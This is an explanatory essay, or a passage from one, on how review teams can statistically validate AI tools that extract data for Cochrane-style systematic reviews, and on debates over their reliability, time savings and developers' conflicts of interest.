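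For the test, the team draws articles at random from the rest of the review. Two people extract the data independently, without seeing the model's output, then settle their differences to produce the reference standard. Where the model's answer differs from the standard, someone who doesn't know which answer is which checks the article. This person should also check some of the answers that match, in case both are wrong. Little of this effort is wasted, because the review needs the data anyway.

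Before seeing any results, the team defines what counts as a major error and decides how many it will accept. For outcome numbers, the definition should include swapped groups, a wrong outcome or time point, a standard error entered as a standard deviation, and a reported result that the model missed.

Finding none is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

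(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 10% after 30 items without an error. A team needs about 120 items without a major error to bring the upper limit for major errors down to 2.5%, one of the thresholds proposed for CESAR.

Errors also cluster within articles, because a model that misreads a table may get several numbers wrong at once. To allow for this, the team multiplies the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per article and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same article. With ten items per article and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the team needs 228 items from 23 articles. With a correlation of 0.3, it needs 444 items from 45 articles.

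Allowing no errors at all is a harsh test for a good tool. A larger sample in which the team allows one or two errors is fairer and gives the same protection against a bad one:

| Major errors allowed | Items needed if errors are independent | Items needed with a correlation of 0.1 | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 228 | 30% |
| 1 | 190 | 361 | 43% |
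| 2 | 252 | 479 | 54% |

(The last column assumes independent errors.) People would struggle with this test too. In the comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues, 2.7% of the data elements that people extracted without AI had major errors. A team with that error rate would have a 4% chance of extracting 120 items without a major error.

The team has to choose its row in the table beforehand and stop using the tool once the errors exceed the limit. The team can then improve the prompt and try again, but only on new articles. Repeated attempts make the test easier to pass by luck. A tool with a true error rate of 2.5% has about a 5% chance of passing each test and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. If the provider changes the model, the team needs to repeat the test.

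Passing validation still doesn't justify leaving outcome numbers unchecked. For a 95% chance of no major errors among 40 numbers, the team would have to show an error rate of at most about 0.13%, which would take more than 2,300 items without an error. Hardly any review is large enough. Validation is a good way to decide whether a model can fill in settings and sponsors without a person checking each one. For outcome numbers, it can help the team decide whether a tool is worth using, but people still have to verify the output.

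A team doing a small review can skip the test. The exercise review has only three trials and 12 numbers on falls, so no sample of its articles could establish a low error rate. The team would do better to check all 12 numbers.

### The case against wider use

Cochrane's editor-in-chief is more sceptical than the joint policy, and in the Nature essay *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* calls the current tools for screening and extraction "far from ready for mainstream adoption". The editor objects that private companies developed most of the tools, whereas reviews of drugs and devices have to be independent of industry, and that few of the models are open source, so nobody can check whether a tool tends to favour trials with good results for one company. The editor adds that both the tools and their users need long training, and that for each review so far, the whole process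 has taken longer than working by hand.

The opacity of models is a stronger argument against using them for screening than for extraction. If a tool wrongly discards a trial, the team may never look at it again. But a person can compare an extracted number with the article without knowing how the model works. Opacity does make it harder to predict which numbers will be wrong, which is a reason to check all the important ones.

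The claim about time seems to conflict with the comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues, in which AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Both could be right, because a team has to learn a new tool only once, while the savings grow with each study. If learning the software, writing the prompts and fixing problems took 40 hours, a team saving 41 minutes per study would break even only after 59 studies, and many reviews are much smaller. A second review with the same tool should go faster. However, a review led by Clark (2025) found little evidence that generative AI saves researchers time, and most of that evidence had weaknesses.

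The New Republic points out that faster reviews could improve care and save lives, provided that they keep their standards. When the otto-SR team added studies to 12 Cochrane reviews, three had a result that gained or lost statistical significance. Twelve reviews is a small sample, and some of the added studies may be ones the original reviewers missed rather than newer ones. Still, a quarter of the reviews is much more than the few percent of meta-analyses in which extraction errors seem to change significance. A current review with a few extraction mistakes could therefore serve a reader better than a perfectly extracted one that is five years old.

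But faster extraction will do little by itself to keep reviews current. Saving 41 minutes per study in a review of 30 studies saves about 20 hours, and a medical review typically takes 10 to 14 months. Concern about outdated reviews is a good reason to speed up the whole process, including searching and screening, but a weak reason to stop verifying outcome numbers, which takes up a small part of that time.

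The editor-in-chief would prefer developers to build shared databases rather than tools that produce individual reviews. At present, teams reviewing malaria treatments for children and for adults screen articles and extract data separately. If AI and people together built one verified collection of all malaria trials, both teams could use it. Careful checking would be much more practical, because the work of verifying a number would benefit every review that used it. Any remaining error would also affect all of those reviews, so the database would need a way for users to report mistakes and a record of which reviews had used each number.

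### Conflicts of interest

The editor-in-chief's concern about commercial ownership applies to the evidence on AI tools as well as to the tools themselves. In January 2025, a Cochrane journal invited Kevin Kallmes, the chief executive of Nested Knowledge, to submit an article on the company's software. Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it* reports that Kallmes and five colleagues disclosed their affiliations and equity in the company, and that the journal published the article that October. On 1 June 2026, the journal retracted it because the authors' ties to the company breached Cochrane's conflict-of-interest policy.

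The retraction notice cites an editorial oversight. In *Statement from authors*, Kallmes (2026) writes that the editors knew the authors had developed the platform and that nobody found any misconduct. The authors accepted the decision and plan to publish elsewhere. The retraction is therefore not evidence that their results were wrong. But the retracted article, by Kallmes, Thurnham and colleagues, reported validations of the software, so one of the published evaluations of a tool in CESAR has been withdrawn.

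RAISE asks developers to publish evaluations of their tools, but Cochrane's policy kept this evaluation out of a natural place to publish it. The policy is defensible, since developers can choose the test articles, definitions and comparisons that suit them. It would be better for independent researchers to run the tests, but they need funding and have to publish before the developer replaces the model.

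Gartlehner, who leads CESAR, works for RTI International, whose ties to Nested Knowledge go beyond an investment. According to RTI's announcement, the two organisations agreed to offer clients literature reviews that use Nested Knowledge's tools. The RTI unit involved provides research and consulting to drug companies. This is not evidence of bias in CESAR, but the employer-level conflict concerns one of only two tools the study compares, so it would help if people with no link to RTI judged which errors were major and released the underlying data.

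Cochrane extended its conflict-of-interest policy to AI in March 2026, and authors must now declare any financial or other interest in the AI tools they use for a review. However, Cochrane treats an interest as a potential conflict only if it is directly relevant to the subject of the review. Someone who owned shares in the company that makes an extraction tool, and used the tool in a review of exercise classes, would have to declare the shares but could probably remain an author. That seems reasonable for the conclusion about exercise, but less so for the claim in the same article that the tool performed well. A co-author without shares should evaluate the tool.

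A team can also check for the bias that worries the editor-in-chief. During validation, it can record whether each of the tool's errors favours the treatment, then compare trials funded by drug companies with the rest. A sample with only a few errors would reveal only a very strong bias, so teams would have to pool their records to detect a subtle one.
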